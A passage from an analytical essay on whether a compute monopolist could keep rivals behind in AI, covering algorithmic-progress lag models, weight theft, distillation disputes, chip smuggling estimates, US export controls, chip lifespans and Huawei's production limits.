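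A holder whose compute stops growing would miss that part of the gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* estimates the difference using figures from an earlier version of the same research. From 2017 to 2025, efficiency doubled about every 7 months for developers whose budgets kept growing. If compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ operations per training run, efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months, or grown 1.9× a year. Future gains at fixed compute may be even slower, because nearly all of that growth came from the switch to the Transformer, which everyone has already made.

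A real rival might not suffer this much. One H100 can perform 10¹⁸ operations in about 40 minutes, and Chinese companies own the equivalent of a million H100s. These companies can already use the methods that need large training runs, and would miss only those that pay off above their own scale. Epoch AI points out that Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their results to budgets about 100,000 times larger than those they tested.

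Better data may even favor those with little compute. In the Dwarkesh Podcast experiment, Patel and Han combined each year's published training methods with each year's public datasets. With 10¹⁹ operations of training compute, better data had made training 12 times as efficient since 2019, and better model designs 3.7 times. Small models benefit a lot from careful data selection because they have little capacity to waste, while large ones can learn from almost anything useful. A rival can copy a public dataset at almost no cost. But most of these datasets were selected from the same collection of web pages, and the gains from more careful selection are limited.

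### More access and better performance

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of falling training costs. The access effect is that reaching a given capability takes less investment over time, so more people can afford it. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that the same investment buys a better model. The largest investor therefore reaches new capabilities first, even as everyone else catches up with its old ones.

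The access effect is enough for a would-be ruler's opponents on tasks with a fixed standard, such as translation. Pilz and colleagues use the term "performance ceiling" for the point where a better model stops being more useful, and the leader's advantage shrinks near that point. In direct contests such as cyberwar, even a small lead may matter a lot.

### A rival that can't get more chips

A simple model shows how the two effects combine. The monopolist starts with *R* times as much compute as its rival and multiplies its stock by *h* each year. The rival's stock is frozen. Algorithms improve by a factor *a* each year for both. If the rival starts with 1 unit of compute, then after *t* years:

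monopolist's effective compute = R × hᵗ × aᵗ

rival's effective compute = aᵗ

Today's frontier is *R*, the monopolist's effective compute at the start. The rival reaches it when aᵗ = R, which takes this many years (ln is the natural logarithm):

t = ln R / ln a

The rival's lag is how long ago the monopolist had the effective compute that the rival has now. If the monopolist reached that level at time *s*, then R × (h × a)ˢ = aᵗ. Solving for t − s gives:

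lag = (ln R + t ln h) / (ln h + ln a)

Suppose R = 10, h = 3.3 and a = 3. These values are close to, respectively, the American lead over China, the growth in the world's AI compute during 2025, and the 2024 estimate of algorithmic progress. The rival reaches today's frontier in about 2.1 years. But it starts one year behind and falls about half a year further behind each year, so after five years it is 3.6 years behind. By then it has 24 times the effective compute of today's frontier, and the monopolist has about 3,900 times as much as the rival.

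The rival reaches today's capabilities in 2.1 years, but the monopoly doesn't end then because the monopolist has also advanced. Faster algorithms can't close the gap in this model because they multiply both sides' effective compute equally. They only make the lag grow more slowly.

The monopolist's lead depends on continuing to build. If it stopped adding chips once it had no competition, *h* would fall to 1, and the lag would settle at 2.1 years. If it also stopped improving its algorithms, the rival would eventually catch up. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that the compute used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. At that rate (*h* = 5), the rival would fall another 0.6 years behind each year.

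### Changing the assumptions

The model assumes that both sides' algorithms improve at the same rate. If the monopolist's improve by *m* each year and the rival's by *r*, the lag becomes:

lag = (ln R + t (ln h + ln m − ln r)) / (ln h + ln m)

The next table keeps R = 10 and h = 3.3.

| Case | Monopolist's gain per year | Rival's gain per year | Years to reach today's frontier | Lag after five years |
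|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 3× | 3× | 2.1 | 3.6 years |
| Faster progress for both | 10× | 10× | 1.0 | 2.4 years |
| Gains that depend on scale | 3× | 1.9× | 3.6 | 4.6 years |
| Secret algorithms | 3× | 1.57× | 5.1 | 5.0 years |

The third case uses Forethought's estimate for fixed compute, and the fourth uses the Dwarkesh Podcast's more precise figure for small models trained with published methods. Both rates come from much smaller training runs than a rival state could run, so they are pessimistic illustrations of the rival's progress. Even at these rates, the rival reaches today's frontier within about five years. The lag would shrink only if the rival's efficiency improved by more than *h* × *m*, or about tenfold a year, while the monopolist's tripled.

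Today's gap is a rough check on the model. If the rival's stock grew as fast as the monopolist's, the lag would stay at ln R / (ln h + ln a), which is one year with a = 3 and eight months with a = 10. Open-weight models lag by 8 to 10 months on private tests, which is close to the second figure. On public tests the best open model is only about three months behind, less than the formula gives even with a = 10. Some developers may have narrowed that gap by copying from the leaders as well as by preparing for the tests.

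Secrecy is already common. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI published details of how it built GPT-2 in 2019 but almost none for GPT-4 in 2023. When leading laboratories keep new methods secret, the methods spread mainly through leaks, employees who change jobs, and other researchers who have the same idea. A monopolist could restrict leaks and job changes more than a company can, especially if it were a government. Independent discovery would also threaten it less if the best new methods only worked well at large scale. Forethought argues that such methods become more obvious as training runs grow. A rival with a frozen stock of compute might test a method, see little benefit and abandon it.

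### Stolen weights

A rival that steals a model's weights, the parameters it learned in training, doesn't have to work out how to train it. The files for even a large model, such as Amazon's Ergo, would fit on a portable drive.

In the frozen-rival model, stealing today's best AI model would save a rival the 2.1 years before it could train an equally good one. Stealing the monopolist's best model in year five would save it 7.5 years. Theft therefore saves more time as the gap grows, but the benefit of each theft wears off as the rival becomes able to train a model as good as the stolen one. A rival that stole the monopolist's best model once a year would never be more than a year behind.

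A rival that stole the monopolist's model would have an equally good model but could run fewer copies of it. If the monopolist had 3,900 times as much physical compute, it could run about 3,900 times as many copies. A single copy might be enough to find a software flaw or help engineers design something, but not to win a contest that takes millions of AI workers. The rival could also study the stolen model to improve its own methods, which would make the theft more valuable than the number of copies alone would indicate.

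### How distillation copies a model

Distillation is training one model (the student) on the outputs of another, usually stronger model (the teacher). *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, counts distillation as authorized when a company distills its own models or when an open model's license permits it. Disputes arise when developers distill a competitor's model without permission.

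AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes an early example. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and had another OpenAI model translate them. They assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages and used them to improve one of Alibaba's models. A strong model had to solve the hard problems only once, and that was the expensive part.

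Distillation can save a lot of compute. Epoch AI reports that DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with only 3% as much training compute, not counting the compute used to train the teacher. Distillation can therefore help a follower catch up with less compute, but it can't replace the large training run that produced the teacher. AsiaOne reports that distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's capabilities or remove the need for advanced chips.

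Some of what researchers measure as algorithmic progress may be distillation. *The Price of Progress* (2025) used the falling prices of open-weight models, adjusted for cheaper hardware, to estimate that the efficiency of running models improved about 3× a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* accepts that figure but argues that distillation from ever better models explains most of it. If so, followers' progress depends partly on the leaders' models, and a monopolist could slow it by refusing access to its own.

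### How much Chinese developers depend on distillation

American companies accuse several Chinese developers of distilling their models on a large scale. ThePrint reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had linked Alibaba to more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July. They peaked at nearly 3 million a day, from more than 3,500 accounts that Anthropic called fraudulent. Anthropic also linked 23 million exchanges to Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models. OpenAI also accused Moonshot at the end of September, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*. These accusations come from competitors, and they cover how much data the developers allegedly collected but not how much it improved their models.

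Even 151 million exchanges are a small part of what a large AI company handles. If each averaged 2,000 tokens, they would total about 300 billion tokens, which OpenAI's chips could have processed in under half an hour at the end of 2025. A company would therefore have trouble spotting the copying from total traffic alone and would have to look for suspicious accounts.

Distillation can also keep pace with new releases. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes a campaign of over 13 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to MiniMax. When the company released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

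By November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had made their models harder to distill. A person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that these safeguards had slowed the company's work and that it had turned to models from Google and Meta (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*). Z.ai missed its November target for releasing GLM-5.5, and another Reuters source said the safeguards were partly to blame (The Business Times, 2026, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*). New American restrictions on overseas computing could delay the model further.

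Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how much of China's progress came from distillation. An American official told Reuters that the US government considered it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. AsiaOne reports that two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed and said engineering, algorithms, data and model design also mattered. Z.ai's next model gives the second view some support. GLM-5.4, released in late November, has 750 billion parameters and, by the company's account, performs as well as models three or four times its size because of a new design.

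The delays so far are small compared with what permanent rule would require. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) suggests that distillation safeguards, export controls and the limits of Chinese chips could together put Chinese models up to nine months behind. That gap would be much larger than today's, but an opponent with a nine-month-old model would still be far from helpless.

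A monopolist could do more to prevent copying than OpenAI and Anthropic can. Moonshot found other teacher models because several American companies sell access to strong ones, but under a monopoly there would be only one seller. The monopolist could also keep its best models for its own use, though it would lose the income from selling access. Insiders could still copy outputs, and the 5,000 answers in the Shanghai project would fit easily on a memory card. However, a set that small can improve particular skills without transferring everything the teacher can do.

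## How much leaks out through smuggling and rented capacity

A rival that copies a model still needs chips to run it, and if it can't buy them, it may be able to smuggle or rent them. American export controls on China are the closest thing to a real test of denying compute to a determined rival.

The test is imperfect because the United States has never tried to cut China off from AI compute entirely. Nvidia legally sold China H20 chips equivalent to about 220,000 H100s before the government restricted those sales in April 2025. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial for certain chips with case-by-case review. The new policy limits sales of each product to China and Macau to half the amount its maker ships to customers in the United States. A monopolist would presumably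 aim for a much tighter embargo.

### Counting missing chips

Smugglers don't report their sales, so researchers look for gaps in other records. The most direct method is to compare the chips a company imported with the chips in its data centers.

The best-known gap involves Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) cites press reports that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, while Nvidia's own checks found the equivalent of about 86,000 at its sites. The missing 50,000 would provide about as much computing power as 111,000 H100s. The gap doesn't prove that the chips went to China, since they could be in storage or in transit.

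Investigators have not publicly settled the question. According to a joint statement by the Justice and Commerce Departments (Department of Justice, 2026), the investigation began in 2024. In June 2025, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American agents and Singaporean officials inspected the company together. The Justice Department then took over a criminal investigation. Megaspeed says its business is lawful. The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) reports that Singapore's police found insufficient evidence that Megaspeed's former chief executive had committed offenses related to suspected false declarations, but are still investigating the company and six other people.

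In November 2026, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List, a trade blacklist. American exports to them now need a license, which Commerce will normally refuse. The department cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not state that any had occurred (Bot Mutiny, *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce*, 2026).

### Reading court cases

Prosecutions are stronger evidence, but only about smugglers who get caught. In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of AI technology to China. China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026) reports that one of them, a contractor, pleaded guilty to four counts in October. A co-founder of Super Micro denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’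 pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026).

Even in this case, the amount that reached China is uncertain. The indictment traces only $510 million worth of servers there, though Epoch AI thinks prosecutors believe at least half of the $2.5 billion arrived. The servers allegedly went first to a company that had no room to use so many, and then to China through a chain of brokers.

Epoch AI added up all the alleged cases through 2025 and got about 282,000 H100e. The Super Micro and Megaspeed cases make up about 90% of that. To estimate the true total, the researchers had to guess what share of smuggling anyone detects. A simplified version of the calculation is:

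smuggled compute = alleged compute × share that reached China ÷ share detected

If half of the alleged compute reached China and investigators and journalists detect 25% of smuggling, the total is about 560,000 H100 equivalents. With the same assumption about how much arrived, the total is 1.4 million at 10% detection and 180,000 at 80%. Epoch AI's full simulation gives a similar range, with a median of 530,000. Its central guess for the detection rate is also about 25%, based on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud because nobody has measured the rate for chips.

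A second estimate starts from the market inside China, where selling these chips is legal. In a 2025 working paper for the think tank CNAS, Grunewald and Fist found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. Sellers' descriptions of their stock implied about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though Grunewald and Fist called the data patchy and probably unreliable. Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of vendors by the likely sales of each and got a median of 700,000 H100 equivalents.

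Combining both approaches, Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought compute equivalent to 660,000 H100 chips into China by the end of 2025. That is about 3% of the world's AI compute and roughly a third of China's. With smuggled chips included, the American lead over China in compute ownership is about 9 to 1.

### Comparing trade records

Two countries should record roughly the same trade between them, so a large mismatch can reveal goods that took a hidden route. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

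The research firm SemiAnalysis uses similar data to argue for a much larger leak. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. One of its main pieces of evidence is that the value of servers China records importing from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan records exporting to China.

Much of that mismatch arises because Chinese customs officers record where a server was made, while Taiwan's record where it went first. If a Taiwanese server travels to China through Malaysia, Taiwan counts an export to Malaysia and China counts an import from Taiwan. The mismatch shows that the server passed through a third country, which may be legal.

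The customs category also covers ordinary servers, which China can buy freely. Nanos and colleagues use price to identify the AI servers, and conclude that these made up at least $11 billion of this trade in 2026. Servers from Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, far more than an ordinary server costs.

An average price can suggest that some of the goods are AI servers, but it can't show exactly how many there are or which chips they contain. It also can't distinguish smuggled servers from licensed ones, which matters more now that the United States allows some H200 sales. SemiAnalysis has a commercial interest in the topic because it sells the data behind its estimate, and outsiders can't check the private sources it also relies on.

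The 1.5-gigawatt figure relies heavily on those private sources. In the Super Micro case, $2.5 billion bought about 141,000 H100e. At that price, $11 billion would buy about 620,000, well short of 1.5 gigawatts. Nanos and colleagues believe the largest source is chips re-exported from the United States.

To convert 1.5 gigawatts to computing power, one can use OpenAI's ratio of 1.74 million H100e to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025:

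1.5 × 1.74 million ÷ 1.9 ≈ 1.4 million H100e

This assumes that the chips in China are a similar mix to OpenAI's and that both power figures cover the same equipment. More of the newest chips would raise the total, while older chips, or a power figure that included cooling, would lower it.

The result covers one more year than Epoch AI's estimate, so the two are compatible. If both are right, about 740,000 H100e reached China in 2026, compared with 480,000 in 2025. The world's stock of compute also grew quickly. If it grew 2.6-fold during 2026, to 52 million H100e, 1.4 million would again be about 3% of the total.

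### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies could use chips over the internet instead of smuggling them. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) explained in August that export rules controlled where chips went, so renting them in a country such as Malaysia or Thailand was legal. Pilz and Khan estimate that about a third of Chinese companies' compute is abroad.

In March 2025, Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of training data, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarized by Fortune (2025). They planned to build models on Nvidia chips in local data centers and take the models home. Tom's Hardware adds that their company had previously rented through a Singapore subsidiary. When Singapore tightened its controls, the Malaysian data center company asked its client to register a business in Malaysia instead.

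A government can end a rental with an order, whereas smuggled chips keep working until they break. But ending a rental doesn't recover the models the customer has already trained.

The American government was slow to act on rentals. Stanciuc reports that the Commerce Department shelved its own draft rules, including limits on sales to Malaysia and Thailand. The department's legal powers cover the movement of goods and might not extend to cloud computing.

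### What changed on November 19, 2026

The new regulation gets around this problem by controlling the chips instead of the rental contract. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a license to export advanced chips if the seller knows that the receiving data center will provide significant compute to companies based in China or certain other countries, or to their foreign subsidiaries. A data center that starts serving such customers later also needs a license, and one that already served them has 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get one. Systems that recommend products or posts are exempt.

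"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s. That is far too few to train a frontier model, but enough to read the messages of 22 million people under the assumptions of the earlier surveillance example.

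The limit applies to a single data center or a group that works as one. A developer might therefore avoid it by renting small amounts at many unconnected sites. This would help little with a large training run, whose chips must communicate constantly, but it could work for running finished models. Chinese companies can also still build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad, a gap that Nanos and colleagues point out.

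The regulation also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for companies based in the United States. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or lose access to chips.

Sellers and lenders seem to have reacted within two weeks. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and that Dell and Super Micro told customers there they couldn't fill existing orders. Data center operators with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their chips, and banks had put related loans on hold. It is too early to tell how much compute Chinese companies will lose, because existing rentals can continue until February and some may get licenses.

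### How each kind of enforcement fails

| Method | How it should work | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Licenses | The seller needs permission before shipping | A front company in an approved country buys the chips, or the government approves sales it later regrets |
| Location checks | Inspectors or the chips themselves confirm where the chips are | Smugglers deceive inspectors, or the host country doesn't cooperate |
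| Customer checks | The seller finds out who owns and uses the data center | Subsidiaries and middlemen hide the real customer |
| Company liability | Sellers and brokers face fines or prison | Prosecutors can't prove what they knew, or the profits outweigh the risk |

As long as inspectors have to check chips' locations in person, they depend on other governments. Fortune reported in March 2025 that the United States had asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips into the country. Smugglers can also fool inspectors. Allen's *Written Testimony* to Congress describes smugglers who disguised other servers as the ones they had already sent to China. Chips that confirm their own location would make this harder, but most chips now in use lack that feature.

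A blacklisted company can try to get around customer checks by buying through an affiliate that isn't on the blacklist. A 2025 American regulation would have closed this gap by extending the restrictions to affiliates, but the government suspended it for a year. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension to January 10, 2027.

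To deter smuggling, legal liability has to outweigh a large profit. Epoch AI reports that smuggled servers can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. A smuggler who buys $100 million of servers and sells them at 1.5 times that price breaks even if authorities confiscate a third of them. At twice the price, the smuggler breaks even after losing half. Bribes, shipping and the risk of prison reduce the appeal, but authorities would probably still have to stop a large share of shipments to make smuggling unattractive. The Justice Department reports charging 17 people in six smuggling investigations, which is few for a trade worth billions of dollars.

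### Whether a monopolist would leak less

A government that owned all the chips and refused to sell any would close the most important known smuggling route, because the largest alleged cases all began with a sale to a company outside China. Without such sales, smugglers would have to steal chips from factories or guarded data centers, and even a corrupt official would struggle to remove 50,000 of them unnoticed.

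The monopolist would also have less reason to delay enforcement. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* cites reports that the Commerce Department paused its Megaspeed investigation after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted the department, and then delayed the blacklisting for months. The joint statement disputes unspecified parts of the public reporting. Still, 17 months passed between the inspection of Megaspeed and its blacklisting, and a government with no sales to protect might have acted sooner.

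State power would not remove the demand for smuggled chips. Smuggling increased as American controls tightened, and Epoch AI cites a Financial Times report that more than $1 billion of chips reached China in about three months after the H20 restrictions began. A complete embargo would raise prices further and give every excluded country a reason to help smugglers. A ruler who silenced the press would also know less about smuggling, because much of the available information comes from investigative journalists. A monopolist with full state power would probably leak a much smaller share of its chips than the United States does, but it would still leak some.

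Even a small leak matters because it can grow along with the monopolist's stock. By the previous section's formula, a rival with a fixed share of the world's compute would stay ln R / (ln h + ln a) years behind. The next table keeps the original growth rates (h = 3.3 and a = 3) and assumes the rival has no other source of compute. The leak sizes are invented, except for the first, which is close to today's smuggling estimates.

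| Rival's share of all compute | Monopolist's advantage | Rival's lag |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 32 to 1 | 1.5 years |
| 0.5% | 199 to 1 | 2.3 years |
| 0.1% | 999 to 1 | 3.0 years |

Cutting the leak by a factor of 30 would only double the lag. For the lag to keep growing, the monopolist would have to leak a smaller share of its chips each year. Even with an equally good model, though, a rival with 0.1% of the world's compute could run only about a thousandth as many copies as the monopolist.

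## Whether older chips and rival chipmakers can fill the gap

Even a monopolist that ended all smuggling and rentals would not have the chips that other people already own, though these wear out and make up a shrinking share of the world's total. Rival factories can also add new chips, but so far only slowly.

### How long AI chips last

A chip's economic life ends when its owner would do better to replace it, even if it still works. Kshirsagar argues in *Lifespan of AI Chips* that AI chips are useful for only one to three years, although companies spread their cost over five or six in their accounts.

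The evidence on physical wear is thin. Kshirsagar relies on an unnamed Google architect, who estimated that chips running at 60% to 70% of capacity last one to two years, or three at most, because of heat and electrical stress. The article gives no measured failure rates.

The chips that companies still use suggest longer lifespans. IFP, an American think tank, reports that developers have kept older generations of chips in frontier training for roughly four years. In December 2025, 18 of the world's 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters still ran mainly on Nvidia's Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100. But these figures don't show how long a single chip lasts, because companies replace chips that break and probably bought many of their Hoppers well after the first H100s shipped in 2022.

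How long a chip stays competitive matters less under an embargo. A company might scrap its H100s because Nvidia's GB200 runs models four to five times as fast, but someone who can't buy a GB200 has good reason to use an H100 until it fails. Running chips less hard should also make them last longer, though they would do less work. The main continuing cost is electricity. Nvidia claims that Rubin, its newest generation, delivers 5.4 times as much performance per megawatt as Blackwell, the generation that includes the GB200.

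### How quickly a fixed stock loses its share

Suppose everyone outside the monopoly kept all of today's AI chips but never got another. If the world's total grows by a factor of *g* each year, the old chips' share after *t* years is 1/gᵗ.

| Yearly growth of the total | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5× | 40% | 16% | 6% |
| 3.3× | 30% | 9% | 3% |
| 4.6× | 22% | 5% | 1% |

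The middle row uses the average growth in the world's AI computing capacity since 2022, from *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson). The top row reflects a more recent slowdown. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) finds that the compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If sales kept growing at that rate, total capacity would eventually grow at the same rate. The bottom row uses the faster growth in capacity to run AI agents, from *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li).

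IFP estimated that by December 2025, about a year after Blackwell chips arrived, they provided nearly twice as much computing power as all the older Hopper chips in use.

Wear would reduce the share further. For example, if 10% of the old chips failed each year, their share after three years of 3.3-fold growth would be 2.0% instead of 2.8%. If half failed every two years, it would be 1.0%. Growth therefore reduces the share far more than wear does, unless the Google architect is right that hardly any chips survive beyond three years.

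A real rival would also start with much less than the world's stock of AI compute. If Chinese companies added nothing to the roughly 5% they owned at the end of 2025, and the world's stock grew 3.3-fold a year, their share would fall to about 0.14% after three years, even if none of their chips broke.

### What old chips can still do

Older chips run as fast as they did when they were bought, even as their share of total compute shrinks, so they can still translate documents, search records and run existing open-weight models. They can also train new models. Clusters of Hopper chips trained frontier models for years, so their owners could reproduce that level of capability and then improve on it as algorithms got better.

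Weak chips handle some AI tasks better than others. A model mostly needs calculating speed to read a request (prefill) and memory bandwidth to write its answer (decode). A chip with slow memory can therefore still be good at prefill, which is most of the work in mass surveillance. Software agents that reason at length do much more decoding, so running millions of them takes newer chips or a great many old ones.

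Training frontier models is harder still. Tse and Jiang, in *The New Landscape of AI Compute*, expect training to stay concentrated while inference spreads across cloud data centers, local servers and personal devices. A rival needs a supply of new chips to keep up in AI research or cyberwar, where relative scale matters.

### China's output in late 2026

China is the only US rival with a large AI chip industry, and Huawei is its biggest producer. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million of its Ascend AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Nvidia will make about 5.9 million chips, most of them far more powerful. Measured in H100 equivalents, Huawei's output will be about 880,000 and Nvidia's 23 million, so Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power.

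Huawei makes roughly 80% of China's domestically produced AI compute, which suggests national production of about 1.1 million H100 equivalents. That would double the compute Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025. But the world's total is growing about 2.6-fold a year, so China's share would fall if it relied only on its own factories.

Much of Huawei's 2026 output also depends on foreign memory.

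| Chip | Estimated units in 2026 | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | High-bandwidth memory from a foreign stockpile, stretched by smuggling |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory |

The figure of 240,000 chips with Chinese high-bandwidth memory may be too high. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese company was yet making such memory in volume. Huawei ships some under its own name without identifying the manufacturer.

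According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*, Huawei still expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026, and Chinese factories can barely keep up with demand. In *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*, Deng (2026) describes the two chip designers as set to dominate China's AI server market. Even if they do, China could remain far behind in total compute.

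Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that one of Huawei's data centers, in Inner Mongolia, has 81,000 H100e and will have 141,000 by early 2028. Its present capacity is 7% of that of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data center, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Yet under the assumptions of the earlier surveillance example, the Huawei site could on paper read the daily messages of 2.3 billion people.

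### Memory, yield and lithography

High-bandwidth memory is the tightest limit on Chinese AI chip production. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million foreign memory stacks before American controls took effect around the end of 2024, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. But SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT, China's largest memory maker, will increase the number of silicon wafers it starts each month for this memory from 5,000 at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028.

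Even so, Epoch AI projects that if Huawei used only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, it would produce about a million H100e in 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's output. In 2026 Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei could get from Chinese suppliers, and it gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, so its output is nearly 200 times as large. By 2028 Nvidia's lead in memory shrinks to 11-fold, but its lead in computing power per gigabyte grows to 9-fold because its chips improve faster, so its output is still about 100 times as large. Measured by memory bandwidth, which matters more for decode, Huawei would produce 3.2% of Nvidia's output in 2028.

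Fabrication yield, the share of chips that work, is another problem. A flaw in the silicon usually ruins the piece it lands on, so large pieces are much more likely to fail. If flaws are spread evenly, then:

yield = e^(−flaws per mm² × area in mm²)

Epoch AI assumes for illustration that 70% of Huawei's 137 mm² phone processors work. At the same rate of flaws, only 12% of 800 mm² pieces of silicon, close to the largest size that chipmakers can print, would work. This may explain why Huawei changed its AI chip design. Its 2025 chip joined two pieces of about 665 mm², many of which reportedly came from TSMC. Its 2026 chips rely much more on SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, and use pieces of about 400 mm². At that flaw rate, the smaller size raises the share of working pieces from 18% to 35%, but each chip has less computing power.

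SMIC can't easily make up for this by shrinking its transistors. Export controls keep the most advanced lithography machines out of China, so SMIC prints fine patterns in several passes with older equipment, which is slower and more expensive. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin. Epoch AI thinks China probably won't have its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030.

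Huawei can compensate for weaker chips by connecting more of them. It plans systems of 8,192 chips, while Nvidia's standard system has 72. But the connections between distant chips are slower, and Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips but couldn't complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia's chips.

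Huawei's longer-term plan is to stack layers of transistors. China has a strong packaging industry and can still import many of the machines needed. Huawei's 2026 phone chip already uses the technique, but its first stacked AI chip isn't due until 2030, two years after Nvidia expects to ship stacked chips with denser layers.

Epoch AI also considers a very optimistic case, in which China's capacity for making high-bandwidth memory grows 18-fold between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030. Huawei would then produce 12 to 18 million H100 equivalents in 2030. That is only 12% to 18% of what Nvidia is expected to produce in 2028, although it approaches the total AI compute sold worldwide by the end of 2025.

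Forecasts beyond 2030 are much less certain. In 2025, a participant in the LessWrong discussion *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* gave China "a very serious chance" of overtaking the United States after 2030, because it might master extreme-ultraviolet lithography just as American developers ran short of electricity.

### How American policy could change the gap

In December 2026, Rhodium Group, a research firm, compared two possible American policies. Under a transactional policy, Washington would let Chinese companies rent American compute through large US cloud companies. Under a strict one, it would enforce limits on remote access and smuggling and withdraw the licenses for H200 sales. Rhodium compared the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms.

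| American policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if Chinese production grows slowly | Gap in 2030 if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7× | 5× | 3× |
| Strict | 12× | 17× | 5× |

In 2027 the gap depends mostly on American policy, because strict controls double it from 6-fold to 12-fold. By 2030 the growth of Chinese factories matters as much. Strict controls with fast factory growth leave the same 5-fold gap as a transactional policy with slow growth.

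Epoch AI's projections make Rhodium's 5-fold result under strict controls look difficult to achieve. In Epoch's optimistic case for China, Nvidia would make about 7 times as much compute as Huawei in 2030 even if Nvidia's output stopped growing in 2028. The two comparisons aren't equivalent, because Rhodium counts Chinese compute from every source but, for the United States, counts only the chips located there.

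Rhodium thinks the most likely outcome is a mix of the two policies, because fear of Chinese retaliation and the changing influence of technology executives will keep Washington from committing to either. The regulation of November 2026 is a step toward strictness, since it restricts remote access and makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign factories. The limit on foreign factories matters because Huawei obtained about $500 million of wafers from TSMC through a shell company in 2024.

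None of these gaps comes close to a monopoly. At 17 to 1, China would still have 5.6% of the two countries' combined compute. If that share stayed constant, the earlier formula and growth rates would put China about 15 months behind. At 3 to 1, the lag would be about six months.

### Whether denial speeds up self-reliance

Nvidia's Jensen Huang and others argue that tighter controls would push China to end its dependence on American compute sooner. Chinese companies that can't buy Nvidia chips have to buy Huawei's, and the revenue pays for better ones. Their engineers also find faults in Huawei's software and help fix them. Epoch AI describes how this could become a cycle in which better chips help Chinese laboratories build better models, and Huawei learns from those models' demands what to improve. It thinks the cycle is at an early stage because Chinese laboratories still choose Nvidia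 when they can.

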